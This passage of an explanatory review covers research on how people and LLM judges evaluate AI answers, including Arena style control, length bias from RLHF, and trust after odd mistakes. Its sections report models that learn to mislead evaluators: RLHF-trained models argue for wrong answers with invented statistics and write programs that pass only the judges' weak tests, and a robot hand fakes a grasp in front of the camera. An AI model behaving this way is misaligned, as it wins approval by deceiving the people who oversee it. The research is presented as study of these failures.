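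Participants who saw only the answers accepted 60 percent of the right ones and 54 percent of the wrong ones. With an explanation arguing for the answer, the figures rose to 74 and 58 percent, and with arguments for and against the answer, they were 68 and 47 percent. Another group saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and accepted 75 percent of right answers and 54 percent of wrong ones.

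In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones when shown either the trace or the two-sided arguments, and overall accuracy was 60.4 percent in each case. The one-sided explanation also increased acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. These results don't support the study's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments truly helped people tell right from wrong. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

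The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how accurate the model is. If readers accept 75 percent of right answers and 54 percent of wrong ones, 42 percent of the answers they accept are wrong when the model is right half the time. When the model is right 95 percent of the time, only 4 percent of the answers they accept are wrong, even though the readers are no better at finding mistakes.

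An AI's explanations can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but the share of correct predictions rose only from 61 to 63 percent.

Two medical studies seem to disagree about whether accuracy affects trust. In one of them, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 people rated answers from doctors and from a language model, and could not reliably tell them apart. An earlier version, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), gives average trust ratings of 4.26 for the model's accurate answers, 4.06 for its inaccurate ones and 3.85 for the doctors' answers. The doctors were writing on an online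 forum and may not have been trying to give their most thorough answers, as PsyPost's *startling study finds people overtrust ai generated medical advice* points out. That problem doesn't affect the comparison between the model's accurate and inaccurate answers, where the difference in trust was small.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found a much larger effect of accuracy. Their 115 participants trusted inaccurate advice about common health problems 2 points less than accurate advice on a 7-point scale, while tone made little difference. But participants thought the chatbot sounded confident however it phrased its advice, so the study hardly tested what happens when a chatbot sounds unsure. It also did not vary accuracy and tone independently, and the researchers, not clinicians, decided which advice was accurate. Some mistakes may have been easier to spot than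 others. 11 percent of participants thought the inaccurate advice about heartburn was accurate, compared with 36 percent for the inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision.

### Expert and lay readers

Readers who feel knowledgeable about a subject may be no better at finding mistakes, although actual knowledge should help. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5, people who rated their own expertise in a topic above 50 percent had a discrimination score of 0.60, not significantly different from the others' 0.58. Knowing the answer to the specific question seems to matter more. Among Palod and colleagues' participants who saw no explanation, those who said they knew the answer judged the model correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for those who could not solve the problem. The 80 percent figure is uncertain because few people said they knew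 the answer.

Careful checkers can miss errors too. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a second check of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had marked as consistent with their sources. The researchers reviewed possible errors suggested by a language model and found factual inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries. Extra text can make checking harder. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of answers about academic papers, reports that some wrong answers added background or speculation that obscured the main error.

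Experts and lay readers differ more clearly on literary quality, where style is part of what they judge. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers who had postgraduate training in creative writing with 516 other college-educated readers. When a model imitated authors from instructions and examples alone, the trained readers strongly preferred human writing, but the others preferred the AI's for quality. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) suggests a reason: lay readers mostly valued readability and rich language, while experts gave more weight to how a story develops its themes.

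In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing 82.7 percent of the time when the model worked from instructions and examples, but after the model was further trained on books, they preferred its writing 62.2 percent of the time. These results concern taste, so they don't show that either group misjudged anything, but they do show that expert readers also respond to style.

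Feedback can weaken ordinary readers' misleading assumption that text which is easier to read was written by a human. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants who compared human and AI texts tended to make this assumption, even though they found the AI text easier to read about 70 percent of the time. Those who learned after choosing whether they were right relied on the assumption less than those who got no feedback, but they did not abandon it.

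## How a taste for style enters leaderboards and training

Companies that build chatbots collect large numbers of readers' judgements, both to rank models and to train new ones. If readers give too much weight to length or tone, the rankings will favour models that write with the length or tone they prefer, and training can push later models further in the same direction.

Much of the evidence comes from Arena, a website previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request, two models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. AI companies evidently care about the results, since Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

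### From a vote to a new model

Developers can also use votes to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust a chatbot so that its answers get higher rewards. Suppose the reward is an answer's substance plus 0.4 times its style. One more unit of style then raises the reward as much as 0.4 more units of substance, and training will favour whichever is easier to produce. Lengthening an answer or adding headings is usually easier than making it more accurate.

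Arena's users then vote on the new chatbot's answers. The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* allow developers to test several unreleased versions under anonymous labels. Arena also shares conversation data with developers to help them improve their models. A developer could therefore release the version that voters liked best and use the conversations to train the next one. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, since July 2026 the site has also ranked models with reward models based on its users' votes. In that ranking, voters' past preferences affect the scores of models whose answers they have never read.

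### Adding style to the formula

Written as log-odds (the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's), the Bradley–Terry formula is simply a − b, the gap in strength. To separate style from strength, a statistician can add another term:

log-odds = a − b + g × (style of A − style of B)

Here g is how strongly style affects votes. In an invented example, two models are equal in substance, so a = b, but A has a style advantage of 1 and g is 0.4. A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or 60 percent. Without the style term, that win rate implies a difference in strength of 0.4, or about 69 points on the Elo scale.

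Such an error would greatly change a model's rank near the top of Arena's text leaderboard. In early September 2026, no more than 15 points separated first place from tenth, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of the rankings. If the top model, which had 1507 points, lost 69 of them, it would drop below the model in 22nd place, which had 1480.

The votes can be used to estimate g because the difference in style between two models' answers varies from one request to the next. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, a positive g will fit the votes better than a g of zero. The strengths a and b then describe how the models would do if their answers were equally long.

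LMSYS, the research group behind the leaderboard at the time, introduced this correction in August 2024. The group's *Does style matter?* (2024) lists four features of an answer: its length in tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model processes) and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. For each feature, the researchers divided the difference between the two answers by their total. A gap of 20 tokens is therefore small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020, or 0.02) but large between answers of 20 and 40 (20/60, or 0.33). They then rescaled the features to make the coefficients comparable.

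Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. One extra rescaled unit of length therefore added about 43 Elo points, enough to win 56 percent of votes against an otherwise equal model. When the researchers left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

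The table shows the overall rank of six models before and after the correction.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Layout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, both small versions of larger models, had tied for sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell well behind it. LMSYS names Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change when both corrections were applied. On a harder set of requests, it rose from fourth to third, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh.

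### Why the correction can overshoot

Some answers are longer because they contain more of what the reader needs. Suppose that, in the invented case, 0.25 of the 0.4 came from useful examples that made A's answers longer, and only 0.15 from a liking for length itself. A fair correction would take 26 points off A's score, but the formula takes off all 69, so it underrates A by 43.

LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining each step makes an answer both longer and better. Its analysis is observational, meaning that the researchers recorded the length of answers but did not vary it. They hoped to run randomised trials, which could show voters the same content in different styles.

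The correction can also fall short, because the formula counts the effect of any style feature it omits as part of a model's strength. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes how the leaderboard's researchers noticed that newer models sounded more emotional, then added the number of emojis and a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Here too, Arena cautions that positive answers may be better ones. The correction also can't account for errors that voters missed, as many did in Wu and Aji's experiment. If two answers have the same length and layout but one is wrong, the correction leaves the vote as it is.

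A single value of g may not suit every kind of request either. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site's researchers noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes on web-search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. They made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search while they studied the difference.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the rules that followed

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". Soon afterwards, in April 2025, LMArena publicly criticised Meta for not making it clear enough that the model it had entered was meant "to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025).

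That version came second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed that the public version lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled answers. TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that when LMArena ranked the public version, it came 32nd, below several older models.

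Style control would have removed only a small part of the gap between the experimental and public versions. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental version fell from second to fifth with the correction on. If its length and layout had explained the whole gap, it should have fallen much closer to the public version. The rest may have come from its tone and emojis, or the two versions may have differed in substance. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles so that people could examine the answers.

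Arena now lists an unreleased model on its public leaderboard only if the developer confirms in writing that the released version will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Scores from anonymous testing stay "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. These rules make it harder to advertise one model's score and release another, but they don't stop a developer from tuning the released model to please voters.

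Arena still uses style control and has applied the same method to other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons that appear in the middle of an ordinary chat. In those comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if their own company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula.

Arena has also begun to use evidence other than votes. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of AI agents that draws on users' behaviour, such as whether they download the files an agent makes or ask it to try again, and in July it added a ranking for factual accuracy. Behavioural measures can have faults too. Until September, one measure gave agents credit for fixing a mistake after a user corrected them, so an agent that made no mistakes earned no credit. The measure now counts every reply Arena can judge.

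### A hand that only seemed to grasp

Training on human judgements produced a misleading robot years before chatbots became popular. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents without giving them a score to aim for. Instead, a person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. The software estimated a reward that would explain those choices, trained the agent to earn it, and showed the person new clips where its predictions were least certain.

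The method worked well when the person could see whether the agent was doing the right thing. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour to make. The backflip was more elegant than one trained with a reward that took the researchers two hours to write. A judge's taste for graceful movement helps training when graceful movement is the aim.

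A robot hand that was meant to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only looked as if it was grasping. The person judging it could not tell depth from the picture and approved. Training made this position more common because it earned approval, which required no intention to deceive. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. This gave the judge a more valid cue, whereas style control adjusts the score after the judgement is made.

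### How training makes answers longer

Reward models for text usually use the Bradley–Terry formula too, replacing the two competitors' strengths with the rewards for two answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the improvement from training with a reward model is due to length. They trained small language models on three sets of preferences: people's choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers from the Stack Exchange websites (Stack), and artificial preferences about conversations (RLCD). After training, the average answer had grown from 100 to 230 tokens in WebGPT, from 203 to 257 in Stack and from 59 to 94 in RLCD.

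To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2 percent of the gain in reward remained for WebGPT, 27 percent for RLCD and 53 percent for Stack. The rest came from a shift towards longer answers. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few of the answers from before and after training were similar in length. When the researchers penalised the model more heavily for departing from its original behaviour, its WebGPT answers averaged 120 tokens, and the shares were 15 percent for WebGPT, 19 percent for RLCD and 57 percent for Stack.

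They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target length − 1|

An answer of exactly the target length gets a reward of 1, and the reward falls as the answer gets longer or shorter. Models trained this way beat the original model in 56 percent of comparisons for WebGPT, 59 percent for Stack and 64 percent for RLCD, compared with 58, 58 and 63 percent for models trained the ordinary way.

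Language models judged these comparisons, but a preference for long answers would not fully explain the result. The longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens and won 48 percent of the time, while answers from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent. Training for length must therefore have changed something else too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for departing from the original model discouraged repetition, so the trained model filled the space with more description. If so, some of the preference for its answers was reasonable, a difficulty that style control also faces.

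### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Longer answers are not necessarily misleading. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined the more serious possibility that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human approval, makes people accept more wrong answers.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on earlier human judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a model wrote programs for difficult problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average, but training rewarded the model for any program that passed the two simplest.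 The researchers chose this reward after a pilot study in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program.

The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge the arguments and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The readers had the passage and 3 minutes for each question. The students had 10 minutes for each program and could run it and write tests for it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from before or after training. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and counted an answer as accepted if the judge was more than 50 percent confident in it.

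| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All judgements that were mistaken, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All judgements that were mistaken, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

After training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. For a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after. Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points, while the models' accuracy barely improved.

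Between 71 and 90 percent of the judges, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the models were trained, so a few gullible judges could not have produced this result. The students had not become careless either, since they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often, which means the fault lay in what the reward measured rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

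After training, the question-answering model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and backed them with more believable evidence, some of it invented. One reader accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. This fits the idea that people mistake a well-made argument for a correct one.

The programs, by contrast, became harder to read after training, with fewer helper functions and more complicated structure, so the judges could hardly have accepted them for their style. The judges relied on their own tests, and the wrong programs now often passed them all. In one example, the program written after training passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests and the earlier one passed 58.3 percent, yet only the later one passed every test the judges wrote.

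The readers also had only 3 minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which takes most people well over 10 minutes to read, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Even before training, their judgements were mistaken more than 40 percent of the time. People with more time might be harder to mislead, although many chatbot users and Arena voters probably spend less than 3 minutes on an answer. The models were small and dated from 2023. The result for programs came from only 10 judges and just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.049). The experiment shows that ordinary training can have this effect, but not how large the effect is in today's chatbots.

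### Whether LLM judges share the taste

Developers often replace human voters with language models, which are cheaper and faster. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied these judges using Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which a language model compares each competing model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They asked the judge for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style.

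Across the competing models, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score for four judges, compared with 0.881 for correctness and only 0.114 for conciseness. These figures don't prove that style decided the verdicts, since a judge that preferred an answer for other reasons might also have given it a higher mark for style.

Changing the answers gives better evidence. The researchers altered the highest-scoring model's answers in one way at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13 percent. Making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63 percent, and an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96 percent. The large penalty for tone is understandable, since few people want a sarcastic assistant. The penalty for brevity is harder to defend, because the instructions for shortening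 the answers said to keep every factual claim. Extreme compression may have made some answers hard to follow, but that hardly makes them worse than answers with false statements.

Feuer and colleagues also built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, safety and instruction following, all with known answers. They conclude that LLM judges' preferences do not correlate with such concrete measures, but their comparison of eight leading models on other tests suggests a weak correlation. Scores on Arena-Hard-Auto correlated at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of questions with known answers, and at 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena. The human votes correlated at 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM. All these figures are imprecise because they are based on only eight models.

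*Style Wins, Substance Loses* tests how judges evaluate scientific ideas, a setting where style ought to matter less. Its benchmark, SciStyleBench, presents 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers in 15 versions each. Some versions change only the style, for instance by making the idea wordier, grander or more confident. Others remove the supporting detail, add a logical flaw or add real substance, and a few combine weak content with an impressive style. People who checked 320 pairs found that 93.1 percent of the rewritten ideas kept their original substance.

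The main results are averages across four general-purpose LLM judges, with and without related research papers to consult. The judges scored a plain version of a strong idea above an impressive-sounding weak version only 55 percent of the time. This is slightly better than it looks, because ties count as failures and a judge that chose at random but sometimes gave equal scores would get less than 50 percent. The bias towards style also varied widely between judges. Qwen3.5-4B preferred the strong idea in 85 to 94 percent of cases, depending on what it could consult, and Llama-3.1-8B in only 1 to 25 percent.

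Style affected clarity scores most, which is partly reasonable, since rewriting an idea can make it clearer. It also affected feasibility scores, which should not depend on the wording. When the researchers changed the style of the ideas and ranked all 600 again, an average of 4.6 percent of the top five and 15.9 percent of the top 30 changed. A laboratory that used such a judge to decide which ideas to fund would therefore choose some of them because of how they were written.

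These experiments do not show where the judges' taste came from. The judges may have acquired it from training on human votes, but they do not simply copy voters. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 penalised major factual errors far more than the crowd did.

### Remedies with measured gains

Telling judges to beware of style seems to do little. In the SciStyleBench experiments, judges given this instruction preferred the strong idea over the impressive-sounding weak one 57 percent of the time, up from 55. The researchers then gave judges a description of each text's style and how far it departed from neutral writing. When a large language model wrote the description, judges preferred the strong idea 85 percent of the time, but their scores also changed more with style (by an average of 0.999 points, up from 0.566), apparently because they overcorrected.

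A smaller model trained to describe style did better. With its help, judges preferred the strong idea 90 percent of the time and recognised differences in substance 76 percent of the time, up from 50. They had mainly become better at noticing substance. Style alone still changed their scores by an average of 0.501 points, down only slightly from 0.566. The model had learned to recognise the kinds of style that the researchers defined, so it may help less with other writing.

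Singhal and colleagues tried to reduce reward models' preference for long answers by balancing the training data so that longer answers were no longer preferred more often. On the WebGPT dataset, this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. Adding artificially constructed comparisons to the data worked better, lowering the correlation to 0.35 and raising accuracy slightly to 62.5 percent. It also lowered the correlation in the other two datasets, from 0.55 to 0.37 and from 0.67 to 0.43, with no loss of accuracy.

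The researchers also tried changing how the chatbot learns from the reward by rescaling rewards during training. This cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128, and LLM judges chose the shorter answers about as often as the longer ones (49 percent of the time). But on Stack and RLCD, they chose this method's answers only 46 and 41 percent of the time. Some of that loss may reflect the judges' own preference for longer answers.

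Detecting misleading answers from a model's internal activity has been less successful. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had identified flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on programs that had become misleading through ordinary training. Rewarding correct answers did help, but developers need a way to check the answers, and they lack one for much of what people ask chatbots, though they can check programs that have thorough tests.

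## What people infer from mistakes no human would make

Readers miss many of a chatbot's mistakes, but when they notice one, they have to decide how far to trust its other answers. A person who fails an easy task will usually fail harder ones, but a machine may succeed at them. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) point out in *Human Learning about AI* that ChatGPT passed a business-school course but could not count the r's in "strawberry".

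An invented example shows how the rule can mislead. Suppose that strong students fail 2 percent of easy problems and 50 percent of hard ones, while weak students fail 20 and 80 percent. A machine's failures might have nothing to do with what people find hard, so suppose that a strong machine fails 15 percent of all problems and a weak one 40 percent. A judge who starts with even odds should reach these estimates after seeing one answer:

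| Answer seen | Chance that a student is strong | Chance that a machine is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 9% | 27% |
| Fails a hard problem | 38% | 27% |
| Solves an easy problem | 55% | 59% |
| Solves a hard problem | 71% | 59% |

A judge who treats the machine like a student will underestimate it after it fails an easy problem (9 percent instead of 27). After it solves a hard problem, the same judge will expect it to solve 93 percent of easy ones, when the best estimate is 75 percent.

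### Expecting machines to find the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people reason this way, using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82 percent correctly and the average person 67 percent, but ChatGPT got about a fifth of the problems wrong at every level of difficulty.

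The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's results expected it to solve about 90 percent of the easiest problems and 65 percent of the hardest. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one problem and revised their prediction for another. The researchers estimated that seeing it solve a very hard problem raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than seeing it solve a very easy one. They also estimated that seeing it fail an easy problem lowered expectations by about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one.

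The rule would have worked if the problems that are hard for people had also been hard for ChatGPT, and it may work for some machines. Failure on an easy task can also be a sign of a real weakness, as it was when Hanabi bots discarded cards they could have known were playable. The experiment shows that people apply the rule to machines by default, even when it doesn't fit.

Experience did not always correct the mistake. In another experiment, 117 participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI solved 66 percent of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78 percent of the easy ones and 23 percent of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for hard problems. At the end, 34 percent of participants chose the AI for everything if it had a name and typed out its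 answers like a chatbot, compared with 15 percent if the researchers had presented it as a "black box". The difference is only about 20 people against 9, but it suggests that a humanlike presentation encourages people to judge a machine as they would a person.

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how people react to odd mistakes, using real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install it is useless but understandable, while an answer about baby food is just as useless and much stranger. The researchers showed each of 905 current or expecting parents one of these two kinds of mistake. The stranger mistakes reduced trust by 75 percent more than the understandable ones. Among parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39 percent asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of the others.

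Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the parents who gave up on it may have lost a good source of advice. However, the experiment involved only one chatbot. If chatbots that confuse car seats with baby food are usually worse than those that don't, the parents' rule would be a sensible way to choose between chatbots.

### Missed people near railway tracks

Some strange mistakes are also dangerous. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments, each with 33 new participants. Participants saw 48 sequences of ten photographs taken near railway tracks, with red highlights on the people an AI had supposedly detected. There was no real AI, so Müller could control which mistakes appeared. After each sequence, participants rated how well the AI had done, from 0 to 100.

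Müller called a miss plausible if the person was relatively hard to see or identify, for instance because they were small, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. A miss was implausible if the person was in plain view. The second experiment replaced the implausible misses with false alarms, in which the AI highlighted an object such as a safety vest. The third combined false alarms with plausible misses.

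| Experiment | Perfect detection | Plausible misses | Third condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | 66.2 | 53.9 (implausible misses) |
| 2 | 95.1 | 65.3 | 78.8 (false alarms) |
| 3 | 95.8 | 71.5 | 65.1 (plausible misses and false alarms) |

In the first experiment, the AI lost 29 points when its misses were plausible and a further 12 when they were implausible. Participants penalised the AI more for mistakes that looked inexcusable to a human, but most of the penalty was for missing anyone at all.

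Where the missed person stood affected ratings more than how visible they were. In the first experiment, participants gave an average rating of 36.3 when the AI missed a hard-to-see person on the track close to the train, and 81.9 when it missed a hard-to-see person far away and clear of the track. Müller had told them that the AI's only job was to detect people and that it could not judge danger. The ratings are therefore a distorted measure of the AI's skill at detection, though they make sense as a judgement of safety, because a train may still have time to brake for a distant person but not for one just ahead.

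Danger may also explain part of the penalty for implausible misses, since people who are hard to see tend to be further away and so in less danger. When the missed person was on the track close to the train, participants rated implausible misses higher than plausible ones (44.9 against 36.3). At greater distances, they rated them about 10 points lower. These figures come from different scenes, so we can't tell from them how much of the 12-point penalty was due to plausibility. Implausible misses also often meant that the AI had lost someone it had already detected, which might seem worse than being slow to notice them.

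Participants rated the AI's performance in each sequence, not its general competence. Their ratings measure how harshly people penalise a mistake, but not whether it makes them doubt the AI elsewhere, which Dreyfuss and Raux tested more directly. Participants gave no extra credit for difficult successes. Many started from full marks and took points off, so an AI that spotted fifteen people scored no higher than one that spotted a single person. A few lapses lowered the overall rating considerably. Participants rated a whole sequence with implausible misses at 53.9, although their ratings of its individual images averaged 69.0.

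Although the participants were not trained safety inspectors, an inspector assessing both how well a system detects people and how dangerous its mistakes are would do better to score the two separately.

### How people generalise from one answer

A railway AI has one job, but people use a chatbot for many and have to guess from a few answers what else it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 such guesses. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks covering academic subjects, practical fields such as law, and reasoning puzzles.

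For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, but the changes were partly predictable. BERT, a small language model, was trained on the text of both questions to predict whether a person's estimate would change. It scored 0.81 for discrimination, where 0.5 is guessing, while a formula that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. BERT's predictions also suggest that people change their estimates more often after mistakes than after successes, with an average chance of 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. In one example, getting a basic question about colour right barely affected whether people would trust a model with complex chemistry, but getting it wrong made them more likely to reconsider.

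Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to explain how a more capable model can do worse. The first can do only arithmetic, and a user correctly gives it nothing else. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, strangely, not the simpler single-variable kind. After seeing it succeed at multivariable calculus, the user gives it all three subjects. With 100 questions in each subject, the first model gets 100 right and none wrong, and the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user is better off with the weaker model.

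To look for this effect in eight real models, the researchers used BERT to predict people's beliefs and compared these with the models' answers. For a belief b that an answer will be right, the score is

right answer: b

wrong answer: α × (1 − b)

They then rescaled the total to lie between 0 and 1. A larger α gives more weight to misplaced trust in wrong answers. For users who would rely on a model if they thought it more than 50 percent likely to be right (α = 1), GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. For users who would require 99 percent (α = 99), GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, although the best was only 0.392.

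That reversal is weak evidence that GPT-4 would do more harm. At the 99 percent threshold, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the scores mean that people would have given every model's wrong answers roughly a 60 percent chance of being right. The rescaling also removes most of GPT-4's advantage from making fewer mistakes. The data suggest that people were no better at foreseeing GPT-4's mistakes than those of weaker models.

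### Uneven ability in newer models

Researchers often call this unevenness "jagged" ability. A model can answer one question correctly and give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much like it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that the benefit of using a model depends on both its average quality and whether people can find out where it is reliable. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that people are good at predicting a person's performance on one task from their performance on another, but poor at doing this for a language model.

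More recent models also have uneven abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), adding irrelevant information to a mathematics problem can make models significantly less accurate, and they often miscount objects in pictures. *BrainBench* (2026) tested eight models on questions with a commonsense trap. They averaged 80 percent on keeping track of how things change, but only 40 percent on questions where a short distance distracts from the need to have an object with you. For example, someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash has to drive there, even if it is close enough to walk to. The researchers designed these questions to trick models, so the scores don't show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use.

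### Two ways to dismiss an ability

A system may make a silly mistake because it lacks an ability or because something stopped it from using that ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias that lead people to conclude too soon that a system lacks an ability. One, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence and ignoring other factors that could have caused it.

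An experimenter can test a model's grammar by asking it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by measuring the probability the model assigns to each sentence. Hu and Frank found that the second method often gave better results. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task, so a model can fail at it and still be sensitive to the difference between "has" and "have".

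The second form, "mechanistic chauvinism", means dismissing a method because people don't use it, even though it works. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that has learned a general method of adding numbers that differs from the human one. If the method works for new numbers, they argue, the model is competent at addition. A model that had only memorised a table of sums would not be competent, because it could not add numbers missing from the table.

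*Line Goes Up?* (2025) describes research in which language models predicted the results of neuroscience studies better than experts did. Models trained on articles with the letters in reverse order did slightly better still, which *Line Goes Up?* takes as evidence that the models don't rely on the features people use. That seems right, but the ability could still be real. The method works if the models can predict the results of new studies of many kinds, but if they depend on some quirk of this test, it doesn't work and the criticism is fair.

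People can also hold AI to too high a standard. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for comparing machines with an exaggerated idea of human ability. Critics complain, for instance, that AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself in training, while Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that people learn from far more examples than common sense suggests. He adds that human decisions are often opaque too. People may likewise overestimate human ability when they describe a mistake as one "no human would make". In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment on choosing between people and an AI, people failed 22 percent of the problems classed as easy for humans.

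### How to tell a blocked ability from a missing one

In Millière and Rathkopf's argument, an obstacle excuses a model's failure only if it actually makes performance worse and is separate from the ability in question. Without these conditions, the argument could excuse any failure, since a model's defenders can always suggest another obstacle.

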